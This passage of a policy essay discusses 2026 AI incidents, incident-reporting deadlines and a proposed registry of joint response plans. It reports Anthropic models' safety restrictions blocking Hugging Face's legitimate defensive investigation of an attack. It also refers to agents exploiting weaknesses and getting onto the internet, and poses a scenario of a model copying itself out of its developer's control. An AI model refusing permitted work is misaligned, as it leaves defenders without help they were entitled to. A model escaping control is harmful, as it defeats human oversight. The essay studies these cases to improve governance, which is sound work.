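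This is a strong argument, and developers do benefit from discovering small failures. But it works only if small failures come before large ones and developers learn the right lesson from them. A developer can fix the weakness that an agent used without fixing the behaviour that made the agent look for one. OpenAI's repairs in early July dealt with a real failure, yet its agents were back on the internet the day the company finished those repairs.

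Past survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose developers had seen 100 independent incidents, each with the same chance of turning into a catastrophe, and none had done so. They could be 95% confident only that the chance was below about 3% per incident. With 10,000 such incidents, the limit would fall to about 0.03%. But the incidents of 2026 were not independent, and most involved models that their developers will soon replace with more capable ones. The current models' inability to do lasting damage is little evidence that next year's models will be equally limited.

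### Reporting incidents sooner

Legal duties to report incidents are the most obvious way to speed up communication between layers. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach from the day OpenAI recorded it, the report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the actual email. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due by 15 August. However, neither law was written to protect Australia, and neither would necessarily cover such a mild breach.

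A deadline like this does not address the 54 days before OpenAI found the incident. It could even discourage companies from looking for incidents, since they only have to report the ones they find. A better rule would also require developers to search their records regularly and let someone else check the search. Anthropic's missed case from January shows the risk of leaving the whole search to an AI agent.

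Reports also have to reach someone who can use them. OpenAI's email to Australia sat in a public inbox, and the news then took more than a week to reach the prime minister. Each country could name one office that developers can contact at any hour and that has the authority to alert other agencies and foreign governments. This would cost very little compared with most proposals for governing AI.

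Too many reports could be as bad as too few. If an office received 20,000 a year and spent an hour on each, it would need about 11 full-time staff just to read them, nearly a third as many as work in the EU's model evaluation unit. Developers therefore need to agree on which incidents are serious. OpenAI told ITPro that AI companies don't yet have a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour and that it was working on one. Regulators should be wary of letting developers write that standard alone, given Google's view of its own case.

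Aviation has a way to encourage honest reporting of near misses. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA does not regulate airlines, so people have less reason to fear reporting to it. If AI had a similar system, the OpenAI team that saw something odd in May might have reported it. Such a system would suit minor incidents better than serious ones, because governments need to know quickly which company has lost control of a model.

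### Preparing a response in advance

A warning is useful only if the people who receive it know what to do. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies focus on preventing failures and include too little about how different organizations would respond together. In a crisis, those organizations might be discussing the problem with each other for the first time.

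Mengesha looks at how other fields prepare. International health rules set deadlines for reporting outbreaks, so countries don't have to decide during an outbreak whether to report it. The International Atomic Energy Agency classifies nuclear incidents with a standard vocabulary, so people in different countries understand at once how serious an incident is. In the United States, each critical industry has a federal agency responsible for bringing its companies together.

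For AI, Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but does nothing obviously harmful afterwards. Developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would make them act, what they would do, and what staff and money they had set aside. The registry would look for gaps and conflicts among the plans.

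Suppose a developer's plan for an escaped model is to ask its cloud provider to shut down the servers, but the provider would wait for a government order, and no agency has a plan to issue one. Each plan makes sense by itself, but together they leave the model running. The registry could find this gap in an afternoon, long before a real escape.

Companies would have reasons to resist. A precise plan limits their later choices and could embarrass them if they didn't follow it. Responding to false alarms would be expensive, and a company that holds staff in reserve pays for protection that mostly benefits others. Mengesha would therefore reward good plans, for example with easier access to government contracts or public computing power. Companies might also have to put up money that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

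The attack on Hugging Face shows why advance planning might help. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safety restrictions blocked much of the work as dangerous, so it had to switch to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In response, Daniel Remler, a former US State Department official, called for wider access to AI tools for cyber defence.

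Giving everyone such tools would also help attackers, who need many of the same skills. An arrangement made beforehand could limit access to organizations whose identity the developer had checked, and only during an attack. Other developers could lend staff, since a company under attack may have too few people who understand how AI agents behave.

All of this helps only if a failure leaves some time to respond. Hugging Face had days, and Australia lost 83 days but turned out not to need them. Mengesha accepts that for the worst risks, prevention is still worth more than preparation, because there may be nobody left to carry out the plan.
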